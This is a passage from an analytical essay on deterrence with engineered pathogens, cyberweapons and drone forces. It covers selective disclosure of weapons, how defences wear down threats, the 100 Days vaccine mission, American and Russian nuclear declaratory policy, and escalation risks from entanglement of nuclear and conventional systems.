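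Naming a pathogen would not always spoil the weapon immediately, because the enemy might need years to develop a vaccine. Koblentz wrote that a new vaccine typically took eight to ten years, though the first Covid-19 vaccines took less than one. A state could also claim to have a biological weapon without saying which. The open literature discusses about thirty pathogens as possible weapons, so its enemy would have many to prepare for. But even by making this claim, the state would admit to breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and it might encourage imitators. In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), Green and Long debate the spread of technology after a disclosure with two critics.

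Biberman expects that states needing a deterrent will reveal genetic weapons anyway. She thinks states without nuclear weapons have the most to gain from publicity, while nuclear states can keep genetic weapons as a secret advantage. There is little historical support for this. Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in the late 1960s both lacked nuclear weapons and wanted a deterrent, yet they hid their biological weapons. Biberman could reply that those weapons were too unreliable to announce. But a government that announced better weapons might be attacked before they were ready.

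### Showing the effect but hiding the method

A state may be able to show what a weapon does without revealing how it works. The United States apparently managed this with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. The operation that passed flawed industrial designs to Soviet agents also seems to have given them misleading details about stealth. Green and Long think the Soviet Union learned enough to take stealth seriously but not enough to defeat it. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a working Soviet countermeasure, but the deception may not be the reason, because stealth is hard to counter even for a country that understands it. In *Selective Disclosure*, Thomas Mahnken also uses stealth aircraft as examples of how governments choose what to disclose and when.

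Holmes suggests applying the same idea more widely. A navy could convince its rivals that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping secret how its missiles and sensors work. This approach suits drones because a public test can show how far they fly without revealing how they resist jamming.

A state can acknowledge a cyberattack's effect without describing the method, as the United States has done over Iran and Venezuela. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) describes American officials as more willing than the Obama administration had been to combine covert cyber operations with open signals. However, an attack can leave evidence. After Stuxnet escaped from Natanz, outside researchers took it apart, and the owners of similar equipment could learn from their findings.

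A state could instead demonstrate its skill on a lesser target or on its own equipment, but that would not prove that it has access to its enemy's networks. The Idaho National Laboratory's generator test, for example, did not show that the United States could reach anyone else's generators. A reputation built on past attacks does not prove that a state has access today either.

A state cannot demonstrate a contagious pathogen in a comparable way, because releasing it on any population would be an attack. Biberman thinks Ebola and Covid-19 may already have supplied the proof people need. These outbreaks showed how much harm a disease can do, but not that a particular government has a working weapon.

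### The Geneva meeting

A state that has hidden access to a rival's networks could let the rival find some of it, as a warning that there may be more. American officials think China may have sent them a similar message about the Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure.

In December 2024, officials from the outgoing Biden administration met Chinese officials in Geneva. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the Chinese remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". The Americans understood them to link the Volt Typhoon intrusions into US infrastructure to US support for Taiwan, and concluded that China wanted to scare the United States away from a war over the island. CPO Magazine cites an unnamed source who said that the Chinese officials' frankness had "startled" the Americans.

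In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls this account "complete disinformation" and accuses the United States of attacking Chinese infrastructure.

If the Americans understood correctly, China lost little by hinting, because American agencies had already exposed the intrusions. The threat would have come from any access they had not yet found. But there is no evidence that China meant the intrusions to be discovered, and the hackers had worked hard to stay hidden. A private hint also lets a government deny having made a threat, which can help both sides avoid a public confrontation. But the other government then has to guess what would trigger an attack and how bad it would be. SecurityWeek reports that the United States regards the intrusions as an unacceptable provocation, so a hint could make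 Washington angrier and more determined to search its networks.

### Giving up one weapon to advertise the rest

Neuman and Poznansky propose a more deliberate way to reveal cyberweapons. A state would privately tell its rival about a flaw the rival had missed in its own systems, and make its demand at the same time. The rival could repair the flaw but would have to wonder how many others the state knew about. Giving up an expensive weapon would also show that the state was serious, and giving up a very destructive one would show that it cared a great deal about the dispute. Because this would happen in private, the rival could back down without public humiliation.

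The method works best for a state with many interchangeable weapons. Suppose a state has 20 software flaws, each of which gives it access to 15 different sites. If it reveals one, it loses access to 5 percent of its 300 targets. If the rival's repairs also close three related flaws, it loses 20 percent. A state with only two such flaws would lose half its targets by revealing one. Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge that revealing one weapon may expose related ones, and that the rival may misread the message, perhaps as a friendly warning.

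AI that finds flaws quickly could make it much more practical for a state to reveal some of them. If a state found a new flaw every week, it could disclose one each month and still enlarge its stock, provided the others stayed usable long enough. However, disclosing a flaw that was easy to find is little evidence of a state's resolve. A steady series of disclosures would be better evidence that the state can replace the flaws it gives up, which would support a threat of retaliation. Published tests of AI models already provide some of this evidence without disclosing any flaws.

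But even a rival that believed the state could break into almost any network might doubt that it could ruin a country.

### Why is a vague threat hard to believe?

Green and Long expect that a government will not be believed if it simply claims to have a secret weapon. A government without the weapon could easily make the same claim. Even an honest threat may be hard to carry out. Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, argue that a state may have no suitable cyberattack ready when it wants to retaliate, and that the effects of any attack it does have are uncertain.

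Suppose that one state in ten has a secret weapon that could do 3U of damage. All the states that have it say so, but so do 30 percent of those that don't. A rival that hears the claim should put the chance that it is true at:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = about 27 percent

The rival should therefore expect only about 0.8U of damage, even if a real weapon would certainly work. Suppose the state also provides evidence that 90 percent of states with the weapon could produce, but only 5 percent of states without it could fake. The chance that the claim is true rises to 67 percent, and the expected damage rises to 2U. Holmes recalls a similar idea from Henry Kissinger, who treated deterrence as the product of a state's capability, its will and its opponent's belief in both.

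Giving up a software flaw does not rule out a bluff, because a state might give up the only one it has. Biological threats could be even easier to fake. Biberman argues that the technology is so accessible that a state may not need to prove it has a genetic weapon. Saying it is willing to use one, with some sign that it means it, might be enough. But if the technology is that accessible, almost any government could plausibly bluff. A cautious enemy might still back down, consistent with Martin's argument that a small chance of catastrophe can deter.

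Suspicion can also provoke an attack. By 2003 Iraq no longer had stocks of biological or chemical weapons. American investigators later concluded that Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about this, partly to deter Iran. The United States cited the suspected weapons as a main reason for invading.

Ambiguous signals also have mixed effects in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), a formal model of a defender that can signal how well it could retaliate but cannot always tell who attacked it. The signals sometimes deter the attacker. In another outcome, they lead the attacker to attack more often, but the defender still ends up better off than if it had stayed silent. A state might tolerate more frequent attacks if they were minor cyberattacks, but not if it were trying to prevent a ruinous attack.

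Even if a state proved that its cyberweapons worked, it might frighten its enemy less than a nuclear state would. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, describe a war game in which players planned an action, received threats from other players and could then change their minds. Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats of cyberattack were less effective than nuclear threats at changing players' plans. Booth and Reddie infer that the players did not doubt their opponents' ability to carry out the cyberattacks, but saw the two kinds of threat differently. Real leaders might behave differently.

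## How fast would defences wear the threat down?

Once a rival believes a weapon is real, it can start building defences against it. Radar helped to reduce the threat from bombers in the 1930s, and a software update can end hidden access to a network overnight. In the formula for expected retaliation, defences lower *p*, the share of the surviving force that gets through.

Suppose that 80 percent of a force would get through today and that better defences halve this share every year. It falls to 40 percent after one year, 20 percent after two and 10 percent after three. The owner can slow the decline by replacing part of the force each year with new weapons that the defences do not yet recognise. If the new weapons also start at 80 percent, *p* eventually settles at:

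p = 0.8r / (1 − (1 − r)h)

Here *r* is the share of the force the owner renews each year, and *h* is the fraction of its chance of getting through that an older weapon retains after a year.

| Share of force renewed each year | p if defences halve it every year | p if defences halve it every six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 |
| 10 percent | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 25 percent | 0.32 | 0.25 |
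| 50 percent | 0.53 | 0.46 |

A state that renews a quarter of its force each year can hold *p* at 0.32. If its rival's defences start improving twice as fast, it has to renew a third of its force each year to keep *p* at that level. At either rate of improvement, a state that stops renewing its force loses its threat.

### Why nuclear missiles last longer

A state can know exactly how a rival's nuclear missiles work and still have no cheap way to stop them. In the 1980s the United States tried to make such missiles obsolete through the Strategic Defense Initiative, but an impermeable shield proved unfeasible despite heavy spending. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the programme as a warning about how hard it is to give defence the advantage.

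Building more of everything does not help the defender either. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a simple model of missiles attacking a warship:

Expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

The number of missiles that hit a ship depends on how many are fired, how many interceptors the defender has, how often an interceptor hits its missile, and how often a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. If 100 missiles that never miss face 200 interceptors that each work half the time, 25 missiles get through. If both sides build ten times as many, 250 get through. The same should apply to cities, where a few nuclear hits would already be a catastrophe.

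The illustrative nuclear force from the first section would fall below U once *p* dropped from 0.9 to 0.25. If defences halved *p* every year, that would take almost two years, while the biological force facing an unprepared enemy would fall below U in about five months. The nuclear force's extra strength would therefore keep it above U for less than a year and a half longer. Its main advantage is that nobody has built defences against nuclear weapons that improve anywhere near that fast.

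A nuclear force that is slow to renew would be in trouble if AI provided a practical way to defeat it. Generous and colleagues point out that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

### More investment can help attackers first

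Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in many kinds of conflict, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They compare this to guarding a border. A small army leaves gaps that an invader can exploit, but a large enough army can cover the whole line.

Their model of software works the same way. A program contains *N* hidden flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the expected number of usable flaws is A × (1 − D/N). For a program with 100 flaws and two equally capable sides, the results are:

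| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

If both sides use similar AI tools, they may also tend to find the same flaws, so the defender would benefit sooner. But the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the defender repairs every flaw it finds.

The pattern requires a defence that works wherever the defender fully applies it, and enough of it to cover every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can meet the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way. They think defensive drone swarms might meet it, since drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn. In a shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they warn that such forecasts have a poor record. Before the First World War, most analysts failed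 to see how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence.

### Repairing software

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including major technology companies, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Their head start is probably short, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

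After a flaw is found, the supplier still has to write a repair, and then every owner has to install it. Verizon reported in 2025 that organisations had fully repaired only about 54 percent of the exploited flaws it tracked in devices such as firewalls. Power companies may be slower still, because installing an update can mean shutting down equipment. If owners repaired a fifth of their remaining flaws each month, about a quarter would still be open after six months, compared with almost three-quarters if they repaired a twentieth each month.

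*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that defenders gain their eventual advantage only if they invest. Leading technology companies probably will, but many other organisations lag behind. Suppose defenders find all 100 flaws in the model above, but one operator installs only 70 of the repairs. An attacker who also finds all the flaws can still use the other 30 against that operator.

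*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why spending more on defence might not solve the problem. In its model, AI both strengthens attacks and helps attackers erode the defender's AI. The second effect grows with the defender's investment, because there is more to erode. A defender can therefore start with an advantage and lose some of it as its spending grows. This is the opposite of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, and there is not yet enough evidence to say which pattern will be stronger.

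Speed matters as well as skill. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of a breach is sensitive to how fast attackers get past defences relative to how fast defenders detect them. AI may change this ratio less than expected, because software already automates network scans and attackers who send deceptive emails still have to wait for people to open them. Defenders can also slow attacks down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

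Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that attackers have a lasting advantage against infrastructure, because they need only one overlooked flaw while defenders have to fix every one. That advantage is a serious problem for a company trying to keep out thieves, but it matters less for assured destruction, which would require access to hundreds of sites at once. If repairs closed off 90 percent of 300 targets, attacks on the remaining 30 could cause local emergencies but probably not national ruin. Imperfect repairs could therefore be enough to defeat the threat, unless the unrepaired systems were mostly in the power grid.

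### The cost of stopping a drone

Defenders can stop drones with guns, jamming, lasers or other drones. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, while outside estimates usually put a long-range Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000, so routinely using Patriots against Shaheds would be ruinously expensive. Ukraine increasingly uses interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. The cost per kill is the cost of a shot divided by its chance of success, so if an interceptor costs $3,000 and one in three succeeds, a kill costs $9,000, well below the price of a Shahed.

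The British government says that a shot from its DragonFire laser costs about £10. That excludes the laser itself, which can engage only one target at a time and works less well in fog or cloud. Guns are also cheap to fire but have a short range. Jamming can protect a wider area by interfering with the signals drones use to navigate or receive orders. However, Russia and Ukraine have both adapted by introducing drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, and drones that steer themselves by camera on the final approach to the target. Russia has also introduced jet-powered drones, which get past Ukraine's defences more often than Russia's slower drones do.

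Even with a low cost per kill, defence may not be cheaper than attack overall, because the attacker chooses where to strike. Suppose a country has 50 vital sites and its enemy can send 500 drones at any one of them. At $35,000 each, the drones cost $17.5 million. At $9,000 per kill, stopping the whole raid costs $4.5 million, but if interceptors cannot move between sites in time, the country needs enough for all 50, which costs $225 million. The defender does better over a long war, because the attacker loses its drones in every raid while interceptors at the other sites remain unused. A state planning a single devastating strike would therefore benefit more from gaps in the defence than one fighting a long war.

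### The 100-day vaccine

After the Covid-19 pandemic, governments and health organisations adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have accurate tests, a first set of treatments, and vaccines ready for production at scale within 100 days of the declaration of a pandemic threat. According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the diseases it tracks had moved to a later trial stage since the previous edition. Research funding for those diseases, excluding Covid-19 and two new additions to the list, fell by 29 percent in the 2024 financial year.

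Funding for technologies that can be used to make many different vaccines and treatments rose by 21 percent that year. But the United States provides much of this money, and in August 2025 one of its agencies ended 22 projects based on mRNA, the technology behind some of the fastest-developed Covid-19 vaccines.

An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire strain of Ebola, has since tested the system in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the international emergency declaration came 12 days after the World Health Organization learned of the first cases, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. Volunteers received the first trial doses of experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case. Yet by 13 September the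 outbreak had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, and there was still no licensed vaccine, according to *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) from CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. The outbreak was still going on in late October, according to allAfrica's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026).

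A rich country with advance warning could move faster, but even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. If cases double every five days, they would double 20 times in 100 days, a millionfold increase. Precautions and growing immunity would slow the spread well before then, but many people would already have caught the disease. The 100 days also cover only the time until manufacturers are ready to produce a vaccine at scale, when most people would still be waiting for a dose.

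In the same example, detecting the outbreak 20 days sooner would leave one-sixteenth as many cases when the response began. Laboratories can look for unusual genetic material in patients' samples or in sewage. *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (Parthemore and Weber, 2021) proposes monitoring wastewater on ships, at military bases and around major cities, so that officials might spot an infection before people felt ill.

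### Why biology may not follow the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future research, and there are three reasons to doubt that defenders would eventually win. First, there may be no practical limit to the number of agents a laboratory could develop, whereas a program has a limited number of flaws. Second, a new drug has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients, while a company can repair its software in hours. Third, a contagious pathogen that escapes the defences can keep spreading, but an overlooked software flaw may expose only one system.

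Better AI may not close this gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND concluded in 2025 that biology currently favours the attacker, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. They identified five broad differences between attack and defence. Moulange says in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that four of them favour the attacker.

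Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, is more hopeful. He expects AI tools for biology to "deliver cures before harms", because they are rapidly getting better at designing medicines. About half of the proteins designed to attach to a particular target now work, compared with one in a thousand in 2022. He also thinks that AI cannot yet invent a wholly new virus, so the most important preparation is being able to stop pandemics of known viruses. If he is right, the list of agents to prepare for is long but finite, at least for now.

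Some defences, such as respirators, filters and ultraviolet lamps, can protect people from most airborne germs without anyone identifying the pathogen. If R0 is 3 and these measures together halve transmission, each infected person infects an average of 1.5 others, and the share of the population that eventually catches the disease falls from 94 percent to 58 percent. Cutting transmission by 70 percent would lower the average to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out.

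These broad defences would also weaken the threat from a large and varied biological arsenal. A respirator that stops one airborne germ will stop most others, so renewing the arsenal would do little to restore *p*. Stocks of respirators are affordable, but equipping millions of buildings would take years, and people do not wear masks at home or while eating. These measures would not stop an agent that spread through food, water or insects.

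### When only one side is protected

Defences will mature sooner in some states than in others. Suppose two states can each do 1.2U of damage to the other, and one then builds defences that stop three-quarters of the damage it would suffer. It now faces only 0.3U but can still do 1.2U to the other. The vulnerability is now one-sided, and the exposed state may fear demands it cannot refuse.

That state could strike before the defences were ready, but that would invite the retaliation it feared. An early attack makes sense only if its leaders are convinced that war is coming anyway, or think they can destroy the defences before they work. Building more weapons is less dangerous and probably more likely, though in this example it would take a force four times as large. The state could also switch to weapons that the new defences cannot stop. Russia did this after the United States withdrew in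 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear delivery systems and described them as a response to American missile defences.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* suggests that the middle of such a transition could be the worst part. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, since they can keep the peace with few weapons. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. In between, states have to arm heavily to deter one another, and any war that breaks out is large. The result fits armies better than pathogens, because an engineered epidemic would do great harm even when attack has a large advantage.

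Some defences are less likely to leave one side exposed. When a supplier repairs a widely used program, it protects customers in rival countries too, unless export rules or mistrust keep them from installing the update. Governments can share vaccines. Cleaning indoor air also prevents ordinary illness, so a rival has less reason to see it as preparation for war than it would a sudden campaign to vaccinate a whole population against one rare disease. Drone defences are more worrying because a country has good reason to keep its best interceptors to itself. An AI model that finds software flaws could also give one side an advantage if only that country's companies were allowed to use it.

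### Defence instead of mutual threats

Parthemore and Weber want the United States to deter biological attacks by being able to detect and contain an outbreak so quickly that an enemy would see no use in causing one. They prefer this to threatening punishment, and want the country to stop relying on nuclear weapons to deter such attacks. Between 2011 and 2015 the United States and South Korea held joint exercises, called Able Response, partly to make North Korea doubt that a biological attack would achieve anything. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reports takeaways from a later RAND study that support part of this approach. According to these takeaways, restricting access to information and materials may not stop a capable state, so defenders also have to raise the expected cost of an attack and lower its expected benefit.

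Unlike a threat of retaliation, a good defence works even when the attacker is unidentified or irrational, and it also helps against terrorists, laboratory accidents and natural epidemics. Hendrycks and his co-authors, whose strategy relies on threats of sabotage to restrain AI projects, still recommend spreading technology widely when it favours defence.

McNamara objected that missile defences provoke an arms build-up without protecting enough people. His objection is weaker for non-nuclear threats. A country that stopped 80 percent of a drone or cyber attack might be able to repair the damage, whereas stopping 80 percent of nuclear warheads would still leave it in ruins.

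The greater difficulty is getting governments to pay for these defences and use them well. When Parthemore and Weber wrote in 2021, Covid-19 had killed more than 650,000 Americans even though the country already had much of the technology it needed. The Pentagon had also just proposed a cut of nearly 45 percent to its main programme for reducing biological threats abroad. An enemy that saw this might reasonably doubt that the defences would work.

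Strong defences might also make leaders more willing to fight conventional wars over territory, because they would no longer fear ruin. That would be a loss if these weapons were keeping the peace, but there is little sign so far that they are.

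## What do these threats add between states that also have nuclear weapons?

The United States and China lead in AI, and both have nuclear weapons, as does Russia. A drone or cyber attack that came close to ruining any of them could therefore bring a nuclear reply, and the attacker might fear that more than any non-nuclear retaliation. The illustrative nuclear force from the first section would do 18U of damage if the attack left it untouched (20U at full strength, with 90 percent getting through). A 1.4 percent chance of suffering all of that damage adds about 0.25U to the attacker's expected loss, as much as the whole illustrative sabotage force does. A real nuclear reply might involve only a few weapons, but the attacker could not count on that.

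### What have governments declared?

In its *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, the U.S. Department of Defense said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". These include attacks on American or allied civilians and infrastructure, on nuclear forces, and on the systems that control those forces or warn of attack. The department deliberately left some ambiguity about what would bring a nuclear response.

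Under Joe Biden, the U.S. Department of Defense considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, or declaring that their sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack. According to its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, it rejected both because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage", and some allies were particularly exposed to them. It kept a sole-purpose declaration as a goal, but in the meantime nuclear weapons would also deter a "narrow range" of non-nuclear attacks, which the review did not list.

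The second Trump administration seems content with the 2018 wording. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators that he planned no formal posture review and thought the earlier declaratory policy "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). The Pentagon has since been working on a narrower review of nuclear strategy. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, confirmed in August that declaratory policy would not change.

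Russia lowered its declared threshold for nuclear use in November 2024. Its 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state". According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the new version requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty and territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists further conditions, which the table compares with the American wording of 2018.

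| Attack | United States, 2018 | Russia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Covered as an attack on civilians | Covered as a weapon of mass destruction |
| Mass drone attack | Covered if it hits civilians or infrastructure | Covered once a massed launch crosses the border |
| Attack on infrastructure or industry | Covered if "significant" | Covered if it critically threatens sovereignty or would disrupt a nuclear response |
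| Sabotage of an AI project | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Russia's "critical threat" clause refers to conventional weapons, so it is unclear whether a cyberattack on the power grid would count. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which would rule out a nuclear reply to any non-nuclear attack. But an attacker could not be sure China would keep that promise after losing much of its population.

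Ukraine has arguably already met some of Russia's conditions for nuclear use, through Operation Spiderweb and its mass drone raids, but Russia has not used nuclear weapons. Under Russia's doctrine, these conditions only make nuclear use possible, and the doctrine lists uncertainty about when and where Russia would use the weapons as a principle of deterrence. Russia's restraint after these attacks probably makes the vaguer parts of its threat less believable. But it is weak evidence of how Russia would respond to an attack that threatened to ruin the country, because none of these attacks did.

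### Redundant, more usable or a substitute?

Non-nuclear threats may be redundant for deterring an attack on a nuclear state's survival. A government that already expects nuclear ruin has little reason to fear a second kind. American officials reasoned similarly when Nixon gave up biological weapons.

Non-nuclear threats could add more in disputes too small for a nuclear threat to be believable. Suppose a state would gain 0.05U by seizing a disputed island. If it puts the chance of a full nuclear reply at 0.1 percent, its expected loss is 0.018U, and the attack looks worthwhile. If it also expects an 80 percent chance of drone and cyber strikes that would cause a loss of 0.1U, its total expected loss rises to 0.098U, and the attack no longer looks worthwhile.

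Colby sees a similar gap in American strategy. According to Liang, Colby worries that a president might refuse to use strategic nuclear weapons because the consequences would be out of proportion to the dispute. He wants more limited nuclear options to fill the gap. Seitz and Sukin (2025), in *Deemphasizing nuclear weapons in nuclear deterrence*, instead argue for conventional strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces, as part of a wider strategy for American alliances in East Asia. In its 2022 review, the U.S. Department of Defense also saw some room for non-nuclear options, backed by nuclear weapons, where a nuclear threat might not be credible.

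A state without nuclear weapons might want a substitute for them. Australia has long relied on American nuclear protection, and The Strategist's *Could unconventional deterrence meet Australia's defence challenges?* (2025) questions whether it still can. The political scientist Tom Sauer suggests in *The ultimate deterrent* that modern conventional weapons could eventually replace nuclear arsenals. A nuclear state might also want a substitute if it came to doubt its own forces. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a rival's large lead in AI could cause such doubt.

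The U.S. Department of Defense argued in 2018 that non-nuclear forces alone do not deter as well as nuclear ones, citing the great-power wars that conventional forces had failed to prevent. That history is weaker evidence about weapons that did not exist at the time. Relying on a non-nuclear substitute could also expose a state to nuclear threats. The United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2018 it reserved the right to adjust this promise as the technology for non-nuclear strategic attacks spread. A state that built a highly destructive drone force instead of a nuclear bomb might therefore lose some of the protection it had gained by forgoing the bomb.

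### Mutually assured debilitation

The Strategist's *Imagining Deterrence Without Nuclear Weapons* (2024) proposes replacing mutual assured destruction with "mutually assured debilitation", in which each state threatens to paralyse the other's armed forces instead of killing its people. Cyberattacks and AI-guided drones and missiles would hit leaders, communications, supply lines and major weapons. Hidden drone swarms would survive a first strike and retaliate.

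The threat should be easier to believe than a nuclear one, because a government could carry it out without killing millions or inviting its own destruction. It would also deter partly by denial, since a paralysed army cannot conquer anything. If deterrence failed, both societies would have a much better chance of surviving.

A strike meant to disarm an enemy works best when it comes first. Suppose two states have 100 units of military force each, and each unit can disable 0.8 of an enemy unit before the enemy reacts. The state that strikes first disables 80 units. The remaining 20 can disable only 16 in return, which leaves the attacker ahead by 84 to 20. Each side would have a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. Nuclear retaliation against cities avoids this problem because the surviving fifth of a large arsenal could still destroy those cities.

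The proposal would hide the swarms, but a single informer could still expose them to attack. The strikes might also be much less decisive than The Strategist suggests. In its scenario, drones and missiles disable key targets within minutes, whereas many of Iran's missile launchers survived weeks of bombing.

Some of the proposed targets are especially dangerous to attack when both states have nuclear weapons. Both the United States and Russia list attacks that interfere with their nuclear command systems among the possible grounds for nuclear use. A state trying to paralyse its enemy's leaders and communications could easily hit those systems too.

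### Would more usable weapons be used more often?

The Strategist concedes that states might start cyber and conventional strikes with less forethought than nuclear ones. This is a version of the stability–instability paradox from Cold War strategy. The more confident two states are that neither will start a nuclear war, the freer each may feel to fight in smaller ways.

Trinkunas and Lin think the war in Ukraine may be an example of this paradox. Early in the invasion, Vladimir Putin raised the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces, which many people saw as a warning to NATO to stay out. Russia kept fighting, and Western countries kept sending weapons to Ukraine, though fear of a nuclear response slowed some American supplies. Ukraine responded by developing its own cruise missiles and heavy drones. Nuclear deterrence may therefore have helped push the war towards newer weapons. The paradox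 does not fit perfectly, since in the autumn of 2022 American officials were seriously worried that Russia would use a nuclear weapon on the battlefield.

AI could strengthen this pattern. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect that a state far ahead in AI could win more proxy wars, fighting a rival's allies or clients instead of the rival itself. They think that if the rival's nuclear weapons still deterred a direct attack, there could be many more wars without a much higher risk of all-out nuclear war.

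States might be better off with more frequent wars if these replaced much worse ones. Suppose that two states relying only on nuclear threats face a 0.1 percent chance each year of a war in which each loses 10U, for an average loss of 0.01U a year. If milder weapons removed that risk but created a 5 percent annual chance of a limited war in which each loses 0.1U, the average loss would halve to 0.005U. But if one in fifty of these limited wars turned nuclear, the average would rise to 0.015U, more than under nuclear threats alone.

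The argument for milder weapons therefore depends heavily on how often limited wars stay limited. In August, Colby said he was more afraid of a regional war escalating than of a "mass attack" on the United States (Breaking Defense, 2026).

### How a conventional attack could look like a nuclear one

A limited war could turn nuclear without either side intending it, because nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. War on the Rocks notes, for example, that American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles but also help trigger defences against non-nuclear ones. An enemy would have a reason to attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles past those defences. Washington could see that attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

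James Acton's *For Better or for Worse* (2019) gives four reasons why this risk is growing. Non-nuclear weapons pose a greater threat to satellites, radars and communications than they used to. The United States, and probably Russia and China, rely more on systems that serve both nuclear and non-nuclear forces. The United States has cut back on spare systems to save money. All three countries are also developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on such systems. New weapons can give more systems both nuclear and non-nuclear roles. For example, if the United States deployed non-nuclear gliders with a very long range, Russia would probably track them with the satellites that warn it of nuclear attack, which would give the United States a new reason to target those satellites.

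Suppose that during a conventional war, Russian generals see a 1 percent chance that the United States is about to launch a nuclear strike, and then they lose a warning satellite. They believe the Americans would attack the satellite 90 percent of the time before a nuclear strike, but also 30 percent of the time in a purely conventional war. By Bayes' rule, their estimate of the chance of an imminent nuclear strike should rise to about 3 percent. If they thought such attacks happened in only 1 percent of conventional wars, it would be about 48 percent. This supports Acton's advice to teach military staffs that an enemy may attack shared systems for conventional reasons. Such training would not restore the lost warning, so he also recommends war plans that avoid these targets and systems that can survive an attack.

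Cyber operations are even easier to misread. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a state could mistake spying on its nuclear systems for an attack, or that malware aimed at conventional forces could spread into nuclear networks. A state could also blame its main opponent for a third country's intrusion. If it expects a good cyberattack to be invisible, it might suspect one without evidence, or blame one when old equipment breaks down. Acton doubts that a cyberattack could permanently disable a nuclear arsenal, and thinks it could at best act as a "pause button". But fear of one could lead a government to remove the electronic locks on its weapons or let junior officers launch them.

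Pre-positioned access is risky for the same reason, even if the state that holds it never uses it. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how China and the United States prepare for cyber conflict, notes that preparations for an attack are hard to distinguish from espionage. It concludes that the risk of accidental escalation in a crisis between them "cannot be dismissed". China's early-warning system may be increasing that risk. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a Pentagon assessment that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles in time to fire back. Under such a system, China would have less time to check an alarm and more reason to fear the loss of a radar.

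Attacks on power supplies could cause similar confusion. A cyberattack meant to shut down factories might also cut off electricity to a nuclear command post. The upper steps of MAIM, which include strikes on power plants, would carry the same danger.

### What changes with three or more rivals?

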